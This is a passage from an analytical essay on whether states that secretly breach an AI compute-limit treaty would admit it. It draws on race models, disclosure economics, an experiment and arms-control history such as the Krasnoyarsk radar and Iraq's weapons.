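Knowing how decisive the AI race is would help, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confidently participants predict progress. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and they pressed ahead with less regard for safety. The evidence for AI is mixed. The best models owe most of their performance to computation, which a government can plan and buy, and this suggests high decisiveness. But developers also differ enormously in how much performance they get from the same computation, which suggests low decisiveness. Decisiveness will probably rise as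 AI approaches whatever level governments believe would settle the contest, so an admission is likely to do less harm early in a race than late.

Two simplifications probably make the model too optimistic about AI. In its basic form, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, both states chose less safety, because each bore the full cost of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. That version seems closer to AI, where both states may be running dangerous systems. The model also fixes each state's budget, so a rival can respond to bad news only by cutting safety. A real government could spend more, and the model doesn't cover sabotage or attack.

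*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about which gaps are dangerous. In its model, a highly adversarial laggard that is fairly close to the leader will gamble on a risky technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the two are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. News that a bitter rival has drawn level could therefore make the race safer in this model, which is nearly the opposite of the result in the table. In both models, a weak laggard is less dangerous than a strong one, and enmity makes matters worse. But they don't support a firm rule about rivals that are almost equal, so a designer should not base a procedure on one.

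### Why an admission is not public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare cases in which both states know the gap with cases in which neither does. An admission informs only the rival, since the confessing state learns nothing new about the rival in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take what each state knows as given and leave voluntary disclosure to future work, so their figure of 6 doesn't show whether a particular admission will make a race safer.

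The same reasoning still helps with the one-sided case. Suppose the rival learns from the admission that it is far behind. In a race with public information, the rival might give up, and the leader, knowing this, could take more care over safety. After an admission, the rival may still give up, but the confessing state does not know how far ahead it is and may continue to neglect safety. If the two are almost level, the rival sees this and races. The confessing state can't be sure that the race is close, but it knows that its rival now has the figures, so it also has reason to hurry. A one-sided admission could therefore bring much of the danger of public information with less of the benefit. This is an inference, and no published model seems to have tested it.

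It points to reciprocity as the remedy. If the rival had to answer an admission with a comparable statement about its own largest training runs, the two states would come closer to the public condition, which is safer when decisiveness is low. But the rival would then have to give up secrets because of another state's breach, and many governments would refuse.

### When being seen supports restraint

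In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses once and then the race ends. Under a treaty, states can watch each other and respond, which makes learning early about a rival's progress more valuable.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g between the two. A disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced developer passes the level of capability that this knowledge can make safe. A developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both developers advance at speed g.

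If each side sees the other's internal capability only after a lag of length L, a developer that secretly races during that lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 1/2), a six-month lag gives the developer a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

Whether pacing survives the lag depends on the hazard rate, which is how quickly a disaster becomes likely once a developer passes the threshold. In a simple case, α = 2, β = 1, g = ½, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is too attractive and pacing fails however short the lag. If it is 1 or more, fear of disaster restrains both sides however long the lag. Between those values, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09 units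 of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. They conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

This is the best theoretical case for admissions, because a state that reports a forbidden run soon after it starts shortens the lag. But in the intermediate range, both sides keep pacing because each threatens to race forever once it sees the other stop. An admission shows the rival that the other side has stopped pacing. If the rival carried out the threat, the first honest report of a breach would end the restraint that reporting was meant to protect.

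In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers never exceed the safe speed by accident, so a rival has no reason to forgive a breach. In practice, some breaches will be accidental, because governments will lose track of companies and companies will miscalculate. Forgiving an admitted accident preserves the agreement, but it weakens deterrence if states can pass off deliberate breaches as accidents. How a rival should respond therefore depends on what it can learn about whether the breach was deliberate.

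Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a more qualified view of transparency using a different model. In it, developers advance until they stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is too slow, a developer that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, so racing for ever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough, both sides eventually stop in every equilibrium.

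The qualification concerns trust, which in this model is the belief that the rival is rational and not the kind that never stops racing. When trust is low, both sides race until disaster. At intermediate levels, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each side would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and better detection means it loses less by waiting. Early stopping holds again only when detection becomes faster still. A treaty that made admissions slightly quicker and more reliable might therefore encourage free-riding without producing cooperation. But an admission raises trust if it persuades the rival that the government is careless rather than relentless, and in this model trust can move the parties out of the range where racing is inevitable.

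Both papers model firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only in footnotes that the results might apply to the United States and China. States can do things to each other that firms normally can't, including sabotage. Still, the two papers and the earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look. Seeing a rival's progress helps the parties keep restraining themselves if they are already doing so and expect to continue, but it can push close rivals to cut corners once restraint has broken down and a small lead could settle the contest. A rival that has already decided to leave the treaty will treat an admission mainly as intelligence about the other state's capability.

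### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a 100-unit prize, worth £2.

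Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round and won, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

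The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice. In the fullest analysis, if the player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the race was roughly level, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would respond with Unsafe by about 1.8. That would raise an even chance to about 65 percent. Simpler versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction that was at least as large.

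The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. In a simpler analysis without interactions between the factors, players who were further behind were less likely to choose Unsafe, though that estimate was not significant by the usual standard either. The fullest analysis also suggests that players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to repeat it when they were behind. These results are all exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they do not establish cause and effect.

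An admission tells a rival that the other side has acted unsafely and may have moved ahead. The experiment offers decent evidence that people tend to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, but only shaky evidence about how they respond to a rival's lead. It provides little evidence about disclosure, because every player saw the opponent's moves, payoffs and position throughout. A proper test would hide the moves from some pairs and let players in other pairs report their own. The players were also volunteers playing for a few pounds, whereas a government deliberates, takes advice and has something to lose even if it doesn't win. The disasters that an AI treaty is meant to prevent would spread to everyone, but a disaster in the experiment harmed only the winner who had taken the risk.

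### Sputnik, the missile gap and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. The cases are useful, but they fit the model less neatly than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of public information and a small gap. Before October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. He reversed course when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. An American test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This is probably the closest historical parallel to an admission, because one side revealed its capability and the other, which was not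 far behind, sped up within weeks. It is better evidence for haste than for danger, since they accept that the space race was less risky than many others. The parallel is imperfect because a written admission needs checking, whereas a satellite in orbit proves the capability directly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as their example of private information and a large gap between rivals. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a credible account of Soviet capability might have prevented a dangerous race.

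That is plausible for the years before 1961, but the model fits the later years badly. Under the model, we would expect the Americans to relax once they knew they were ten times ahead, but they had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case also differs from the model, which concerns who first masters a new technology rather than how many missiles each side has. The case still shows that a rival can react strongly to a capability that doesn't exist, and that learning the truth doesn't necessarily stop a programme already under way.

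Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of private information and a small gap. It developed nuclear weapons in secret, assembled the first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and then dismantled them. No rival raced to match it. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy, but they also write that South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were, which hardly fits a small gap. Secrecy may not be the reason, since South Africa's neighbours may have been unable to build a bomb and the two superpowers already had thousands. Exposure threatened South Africa with isolation or retaliation, so the case is more relevant to preventive action than to racing. Despite the secrecy, the United States grew suspicious when South Africa refused inspections of its reactors, and it cut off exports of nuclear fuel.

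Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example of public information and a large gap. Under the treaty, most states accept that they will not catch up with the nuclear powers. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but chose not to race. This is the best example of conceding the lead. The size of the gap is only one explanation, because the treaty also offers help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that pursued a bomb would risk strong retaliation. North Korea built one anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity. A rival is therefore more likely to concede when it is far behind and gets something in return.

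### What a rival makes of silence

A state that stays silent about a breach may fare no better than one that admits it, because its rivals will assume the worst. During the Second World War, the Americans knew little about Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and built their own partly because they feared Germany would get there first. Einstein later said he would not have supported the effort had he known that the Germans would fail. The Soviet Union likewise did not disclose how many missiles it really had, so the US Air Force's estimate went uncorrected for years.

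But both cases involved a rival that was already afraid. We can work out how silence affects a rival with no particular suspicion from the confession rates assumed earlier, under which 55 of 200 states in breach come forward. If a rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that another state is in breach, and that state admits nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to 3.7 percent. If it starts at 40 percent, it should end at about 33 percent. Silence is slightly reassuring in both cases, because most states that report no breach have not committed one.

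This changes when the rival finds evidence of its own. A breach discovered after the state has kept silent looks far more deliberate than one it admitted, and a rival that has to guess the programme's size will probably overestimate it. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, a rival that thinks the programme is closer to completion than it is is more likely to attack, even though the true figures might have prevented an attack.

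If a state in breach stays silent, its rivals will respond to whatever their intelligence services find, so silence may not keep them calm. If they have found nothing, an admission causes alarm that silence might have avoided. That admission is most dangerous if it shows that the state and a rival are nearly level late in a decisive race. If the rivals have already photographed an undeclared data centre and suspect a training run ten times larger than the real one, an admission with figures they can check may be the quickest way to lower their estimate.

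## Judging whether a state will admit a breach

A government that discovers a breach has to weigh the response an admission would provoke against the chance that its rivals will find out anyway. Economists have studied the same choice for people who cause accidents and companies that pollute. For an AI treaty, their analysis also has to account for what an admission can reveal to rivals about the state's capability, since a company that reports a chemical spill doesn't usually give its competitors an advantage.

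### When an admission costs less than silence

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider people who have committed a harmful act and can report it to an enforcement authority. The authority examines a fraction p of those who report nothing, and anyone it catches pays the full penalty, S. Those who report pay a smaller penalty, s, and face no examination. (The paper uses different letters.) A person who stays silent pays pS on average, so reporting is worthwhile if s is no larger than pS.

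If the penalty S for an unreported act is 10 and the chance p of catching it is 0.3, the authority can set a penalty of up to 3 for a reported act, a discount of 7. If p is 0.9, a discount of 1 is enough. The authority therefore has to offer the largest discounts to the offenders it is least likely to catch. This leniency need not encourage the act, because when the penalty s for a reported act is exactly pS, offenders expect the same penalty whether or not they report. The law deters them as well as before, and the authority saves the cost of examining people who have already confessed.

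Strategic loss, L, changes the comparison. A state that admits a breach bears s + L for certain. A state that stays silent bears nothing unless others detect the breach, and then it bears S + L, because detection also reveals its capability. It should admit when

s + L < p(S + L)

Let S = 10, s = 2 and L = 5. These numbers, like the others used with the inequality, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any treaty. The state loses 7 if it admits the breach and 15p on average if it stays silent, so it admits the breach only if p exceeds 0.47. Without the strategic loss, the threshold would be 0.2.

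When the chance of detection is 0.3, the state's expected loss from staying silent is 4.5. Even if the treaty waives the penalty, the state still loses 5 by admitting the breach, so it stays silent. If a confidential channel cuts the loss from revealing information through an admission to 1, while the loss from detection stays the same, the total loss from admitting is 3 and the state comes forward. In this example, the state will admit the breach only if the information is protected, however lenient the penalty.

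Rearranging the inequality gives the largest penalty that a state would accept for an admission:

s < pS − (1 − p)L

The table shows that ceiling for S = 10.

| Chance of detection | No strategic loss | Loss of 5 from admission or detection | Loss of 1 from admission, 5 from detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | No penalty is low enough | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | No penalty is low enough | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
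| 0.7 | 7 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

In the third column, a penalty can work only if the chance of detection exceeds one third. Below that, the other parties would have to reward the state for coming forward. In the last column, if the chance of detection exceeds 0.2, the treaty can impose a larger penalty than it could if there were no strategic loss, because a state that fears exposure will accept a larger penalty to avoid it.

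The last column also matters for deterrence. If the parties create a confidential channel but leave the penalty for an admission at 2, a state with a 0.3 chance of detection expects to lose 3 from a breach instead of 4.5, so breaches become more attractive. The parties can restore most of the deterrence by raising the penalty to a little under 3.5. A treaty that better protects states that admit breaches can therefore penalize them more without discouraging admissions.

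### What moves the threshold

The full penalty may be small for the states that matter most. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto decisions, so neither should expect severe punishment from the treaty's own institutions. With S = 3 and L = 5, a state offered a complete waiver will still stay silent unless p exceeds 0.625.

The relevant p is also lower than the chance of an inspection, because inspectors can miss a real breach. Kaplow and Shavell allow for such errors in their account of examinations. If inspectors have a 60 percent chance of visiting the right site but overlook the breach a quarter of the time, p is 0.45, just below the 0.47 in the first example.

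Detection usually comes later than an admission would, and secrets about AI lose their value quickly. If the strategic loss would fall from 5 to 2 by the time others discovered the breach, the state compares a loss of 7 from admitting it with an expected loss of 12p from staying silent, where p is the probability of detection. It admits the breach only if p exceeds 0.58. Rapid progress in AI therefore gives a government a reason to delay an admission.

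Better monitoring encourages admission less than we might expect. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that AI tools will make breaches easier to detect and let a rival infer more from whatever it sees, which would raise both p and L. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and L stays at 5, a state that was already willing to confess becomes more willing. But if L also rises to 12, the state expects to lose 14 by confessing and 13.2 by staying silent, so it stops confessing. Daley argues from the history of arms control and offers no measurements, so it remains unclear which effect would be larger.

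Caution can make a state more likely to admit a breach. Kaplow and Shavell note that people who dislike risk benefit from accepting a known penalty instead of facing an uncertain one. A cautious government might admit a breach and accept a certain loss of 7 rather than hide it and face a 40 percent chance of losing 15, even though the average loss from hiding it is only 6.

Kaplow and Shavell also ask why so many offenders keep quiet in practice. They think the discount is often too small. Some offenders underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, while others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. An offender may also not realise that it has broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is on a list of regulated toxins. A government could easily be in that position if a company on its territory miscounts the operations in a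 training run. Leniency can't get a government to admit a breach it doesn't know about, so the treaty also needs rules that make companies report to their governments.

### Gains the state would have to give up

A forbidden model is worth something to the state that has it. Let G be the value of the gains that the treaty would take away, whether the state confesses or others catch it. A silent state keeps them if nobody finds out, so it admits when

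s + L + G < p(S + L + G)

With G = 4, a state loses 11 by admitting the breach and expects to lose 19p by staying silent, which raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.58. If states that confess must give up the model but states caught by others can keep it, the expected loss from silence is only 15p and the threshold rises to 0.73. A treaty should therefore require a confessing state to give up only what a caught state could also be made to give up.

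The knowledge gained from a breach is harder to deal with, because the state cannot give it up. Researchers who complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP learn which methods work at that scale and which fail, and they will still know this after the state destroys the model. They can use that knowledge to improve their lawful runs. The state keeps the knowledge whether it admits the breach, is caught or goes undetected, so the knowledge does not affect its choice between admission and silence.

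The value of the knowledge gained does affect the earlier decision to break the limit. If the knowledge is worth 8 and a state loses 7 by admitting the breach, it can exceed the limit, confess at once, hand over everything the treaty requires and still come out ahead by 1. If a confidential channel reduces the strategic loss to 1, it comes out ahead by 5. Leniency works only alongside fairly good detection. When the chance of detection is 0.3, raising the penalty for an admission won't deter the breach, because the state can stay silent at an expected loss of 4.5. At 0.7, the expected loss from silence is 10.5, so the treaty could set a penalty of up to 9.5 for a confidential admission, enough to leave the state worse off for having broken the limit.

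*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement to punish breaches by more than the advantage gained. This would deter states from breaking a limit to learn from the breach, but it would also remove most of the reward for confessing if applied without exception. Manheim hopes that a future superintelligent AI would enforce the agreement, which treaty designers can hardly count on.

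### Whether silence gives a state away

Another body of theory suggests that states might admit breaches even if offered no leniency, because others would infer a breach from their silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the argument to work by Grossman, Milgrom and others around 1980. The argument concerns businesses that know the quality of their products and can prove it cheaply. Customers treat all silent businesses alike, so the best of them has a reason to disclose. Once it does, the next best has the same reason, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

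Suppose five states have treaty breaches that measure 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each wants to appear as compliant as possible and can prove its own figure, and the proof itself has no downside. If all stay silent, rivals assume the average, 2, for each. The states at 0 and 1 do better by proving their figures. Rivals then assume 3 for the remaining states, so the state at 2 discloses, and then the state at 3 does too. The state at 4 may as well disclose, since everyone can now work out its figure.

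Unravelling stops early if disclosure itself harms the state that discloses. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, attributes this result to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. In the example, suppose disclosure adds a harm of 1.2 in the same units. The state at 2 would then bear a total of 3.2 if it disclosed, but only a suspicion of 3 if it didn't. It therefore stays silent along with the two worse offenders, and rivals can't tell the three apart.

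Admitting a breach can harm a state strategically by revealing its AI capability to rivals. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A state's secrets about its AI capability are a close equivalent. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu adds that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which could explain why managers report some figures late. Governments may likewise delay admitting a breach until the capability it reveals is out of date.

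Silence also reveals less when outsiders can't be sure that a government has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings, and Smith credits him with this explanation. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all governments don't know what their companies did. Rivals must allow for this when a government is silent, so the states at 3 and 4 can stay silent, and rivals should assume a breach of only about 2.4.

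A treaty could make silence more revealing by requiring every government to investigate its companies and regularly sign a statement that it knows of no breach. Ignorance would then be a weaker excuse, although a government could still lie. The investigation matters as much as the signature, because a government might otherwise choose not to look for breaches. Jin and colleagues mention that disclosure is sometimes incomplete because sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. They also describe a theory in which a firm withholds even good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. A government that has admitted a small breach might likewise find it harder to explain its silence about a larger one.

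Jin and colleagues tested the basic argument in a laboratory with 324 people over 45 rounds. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more from higher guesses, and the second from accurate ones. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 withheld it and earned more by doing so, because the guessers were too trusting. Players converged on the theoretical prediction only in a version where they switched roles and learned the true number after every round.

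Governments seldom get such feedback about each other's secrets, so they may never learn how much to infer from silence. Intelligence analysts are probably more suspicious than paid volunteers, but they aren't necessarily accurate. Participants in the experiment also couldn't lie, so its results are a poor guide to admissions that nobody can check.

### States that want to look strong

A government may want to look strong to its own citizens as well as to its rivals, in which case revealing its capability is a benefit rather than a strategic loss. Such a government could gain even from a false confession. If the penalty for admitting a breach is 2 and the boost to its reputation is worth 3, it gains 1 by confessing to a training run that never took place. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production show that a government will claim a capability it lacks when the penalty is small.

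Leniency makes states more likely to exaggerate their capability through a false confession, because it reduces the penalty for confessing. One remedy is to make the state prove the breach by giving inspectors the model. They could then test it and compare the claimed computation with the chips and electricity available. A separate penalty for overstating a breach would also help. But honest states would face the same checks, which reveal more than a bare admission, so the treaty should require only enough evidence to rule out a large exaggeration. Keeping admissions confidential should also discourage exaggeration, since fewer states would hear the claim.

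### What leniency should require

States need to know how an admitted breach will be treated before they decide whether to admit one. In Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. The same text should set the terms of leniency, because a government that has to negotiate them afterwards must first reveal what it has done.

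The state should stop the run. Kaplow and Shavell observe that early notice of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and the same holds for a model still in training. If the state halts an 87-day run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 14 days, it has used only about 5 × 10²⁴. That still breaks a limit of 10²⁴, but the unfinished model will probably be much weaker. These early reports should earn the largest reduction in penalty. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for offenders who confess when the police have little evidence and a small one for those who wait until the evidence has mounted. A state that admits a breach only in reply to a well-founded accusation should therefore get a smaller reduction than one that comes forward unprompted.

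The state must also lose the use of the model. Handing it to the treaty's technical body would reveal the state's most sensitive secret to its main rival, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues that body shares everything it learns with the US and Chinese governments. Sealing the model seems better. The state would store the trained parameters under locks that it and the technical body control jointly, so that neither could run the model alone. The state could also delete the model under supervision. Neither method would prove that no copy survives, so the other parties would have to keep monitoring the chips on which a copy might run.

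A state may also confess to less than it did. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to acts of different seriousness and find that an offender will report the true act instead of a lesser one only if the saving from understating it does not exceed the expected penalty for the lie. Suppose the penalty is 4 for admitting a large breach, 1 for admitting a small one, and 10 in total for a state caught admitting only a small breach when it committed a large one. States will then tell the whole truth if the chance of catching the lie is at least one third. If a full admission also carries a strategic loss of 5 and a partial one a loss of only 1, rising to 5 if the truth comes out, the chance has to be at least 0.54. Inspectors should therefore keep looking after a state has confessed, and the state should forfeit leniency if they find that it left out something it knew.

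In return, the other parties should promise not to exploit the report. A rival that has learned that a certain run is feasible will take this into account in its own plans, whatever it has signed, but it can make promises about actions that others can observe. For example, it can promise not to attack the admitted facility while the state cooperates, and not to cite the breach as grounds for exceeding its own limits. The article on sabotage in the draft by Scher and colleagues would need amending to match. If such a promise reduced the loss from admitting a breach from 5 to 3, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.47 to 0.33. The reduction depends on whether the confessing state believes the promise, which it may not if the parties are bitter enemies.

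### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1989

The closest evidence of how states decide whether to admit a breach comes from weapons agreements. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the most useful case because internal papers from both the American and Soviet governments are available. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that an American satellite detected the new radar in July 1983. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border.

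The Americans soon understood the radar fairly well. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes an internal CIA report of June 1986 that correctly identified the radar's purpose, which was to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system. The Soviet Union had chosen the site to save money and be near transport links. American politicians were often more suspicious. Twenty senators wrote to President Reagan that the radar's power and location strongly suggested it would direct a missile defence.

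Soviet officials knew they were in breach. Katayev (1986), who worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Moscow still maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In September 1987 it let members of the US Congress, whose group took more than 1,000 photographs, visit the site. Two months later, five senior officials signed a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which answered the American complaint by pointing to a US radar in Greenland. According to Hoffman, they recommended pressing Washington for concessions in exchange for action on the radar.

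By staying silent about its violation, the Soviet Union risked losing new arms agreements with the United States. In July 1988, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* gave Reagan two options. Under both, the United States would refuse to conclude START, a treaty to reduce strategic nuclear weapons, until the Soviet Union resolved the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that when talks in Geneva broke up soon afterwards, Washington said publicly that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood.

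The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach in October 1989. He told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. This barely counts as an admission in the sense used here, because the Americans had already proved most of what he admitted, and it revealed almost nothing about Soviet capability. It did add evidence of intent, and a senior State Department official called it "encouraging", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that it also removed an argument for America's missile defence programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that demolition had begun, and the two countries signed START in July 1991.

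The inequality predicts that the Soviet Union would have admitted the breach several years earlier, because detection was certain and there was little left to reveal. It leaves out at least two reasons for not admitting the breach that seem to have mattered. The Soviet leadership hoped to trade the radar for something, and would have lost that chance by admitting the breach without getting anything in return. An admission would also have embarrassed the government at home. Shevardnadze responded to this problem by implying that the military had misled civilian leaders and that learning the whole truth had taken time. Hoffman considers this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum himself.

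American officials had looked for ways to make the correction easier. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* favoured having the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and salvage part of its investment for other uses, while both governments issued a joint statement on the treaty. This resembles leniency with conditions, since the United States insisted on ending the forbidden capability but was flexible about the rest.

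Another Soviet site shows that a state may be more reluctant to reveal weakness than a breach. The Pentagon had claimed that lasers at Sary Shagan could attack satellites. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested inviting Americans to see that the claim was wrong. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. Seven months later the Soviet government let visitors into Krasnoyarsk, where they could see an actual violation. When American scientists reached Sary Shagan in 1989, one of them called its lasers "sort of a relic".

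### Russia's biological weapons, 1992

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. After anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Western governments suspected the truth early but learned the programme's scale only when a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited several Soviet laboratories in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia declared to the United Nations that it had inherited an offensive programme.

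The admission officially confirmed the breach and gave the other governments grounds to ask to see more. It added much less information about the weapons, and Western officials considered the declaration incomplete. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on reciprocal visits that September, but the process broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. In recent years the United States has again accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

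The timing fits the inequality reasonably well. The defector had made exposure more likely and left less to keep secret, while Russia badly wanted Western economic help. Yeltsin could also blame a state that no longer existed. But the case also shows that a state can benefit from confessing only in part. Russia gained some goodwill from a general admission while withholding the details, which the other parties had no power to demand.

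### South Korea's nuclear experiments, 2004

South Korea's admission in 2004 comes closest to the kind a treaty designer would want. That August, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium without declaring it. It also disclosed that scientists had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in an experiment in the early 1980s. The government said it had not authorised the work.

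The agency's inspectors had already found unexplained traces of plutonium in the late 1990s and had asked about the laser research. More importantly, South Korea had just brought into force an agreement that required it to declare more and gave inspectors wider access, so it could expect the inspectors to learn more.

The admission included dates, quantities and the names of the facilities. Some of the uranium was enriched to 77 percent, not far below the level usual in weapons, but the amount was thousands of times too small for a bomb. The agency's board expressed serious concern in November but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency later concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. North Korea, however, used the experiments as a reason to stay away from talks about its own nuclear programme.

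Every term in the inequality favoured admission in South Korea's case. The chance of detection had risen, the strategic loss was small, and the government could expect mild treatment if it cooperated. The case supports giving states a chance to correct old declarations when inspectors gain new powers. It is weak evidence of how a state would behave after a large breach, since South Korea was admitting to laboratory experiments and had an American security guarantee.

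### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq had the opposite problem. After its defeat in 1991, it had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under UN supervision. That summer it secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons, without keeping enough records to satisfy inspectors later. The United States and many other governments still believed it was hiding weapons, and Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, could not be sure that it wasn't.

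After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. This account calls for some caution, because a deposed ruler has reasons to make his decisions sound calculated. Missing records also made the truth hard to prove, and Iraqi officials feared that inspections would help the United States plan an attack.

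Under threat of war, Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and declared the next month that it had no banned weapons. The central claim was true, but years of concealment had left Iraq with little credibility. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

Saddam had misjudged how much ambiguity would harm him. Kaplow and Shavell give this kind of misjudgment as one explanation for why people stay silent when candour would have served them better. He also had to consider both Washington and Tehran. Public proof that Iraq had disarmed might have reassured Washington, but it would also have revealed to Tehran that its old enemy was weak.

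## Sending the admission through a confidential channel

Saddam Hussein could not prove to Washington that he had disarmed without also proving it to Tehran. A confidential channel can separate such audiences by letting a state send an admission only to named recipients who need to act on it.

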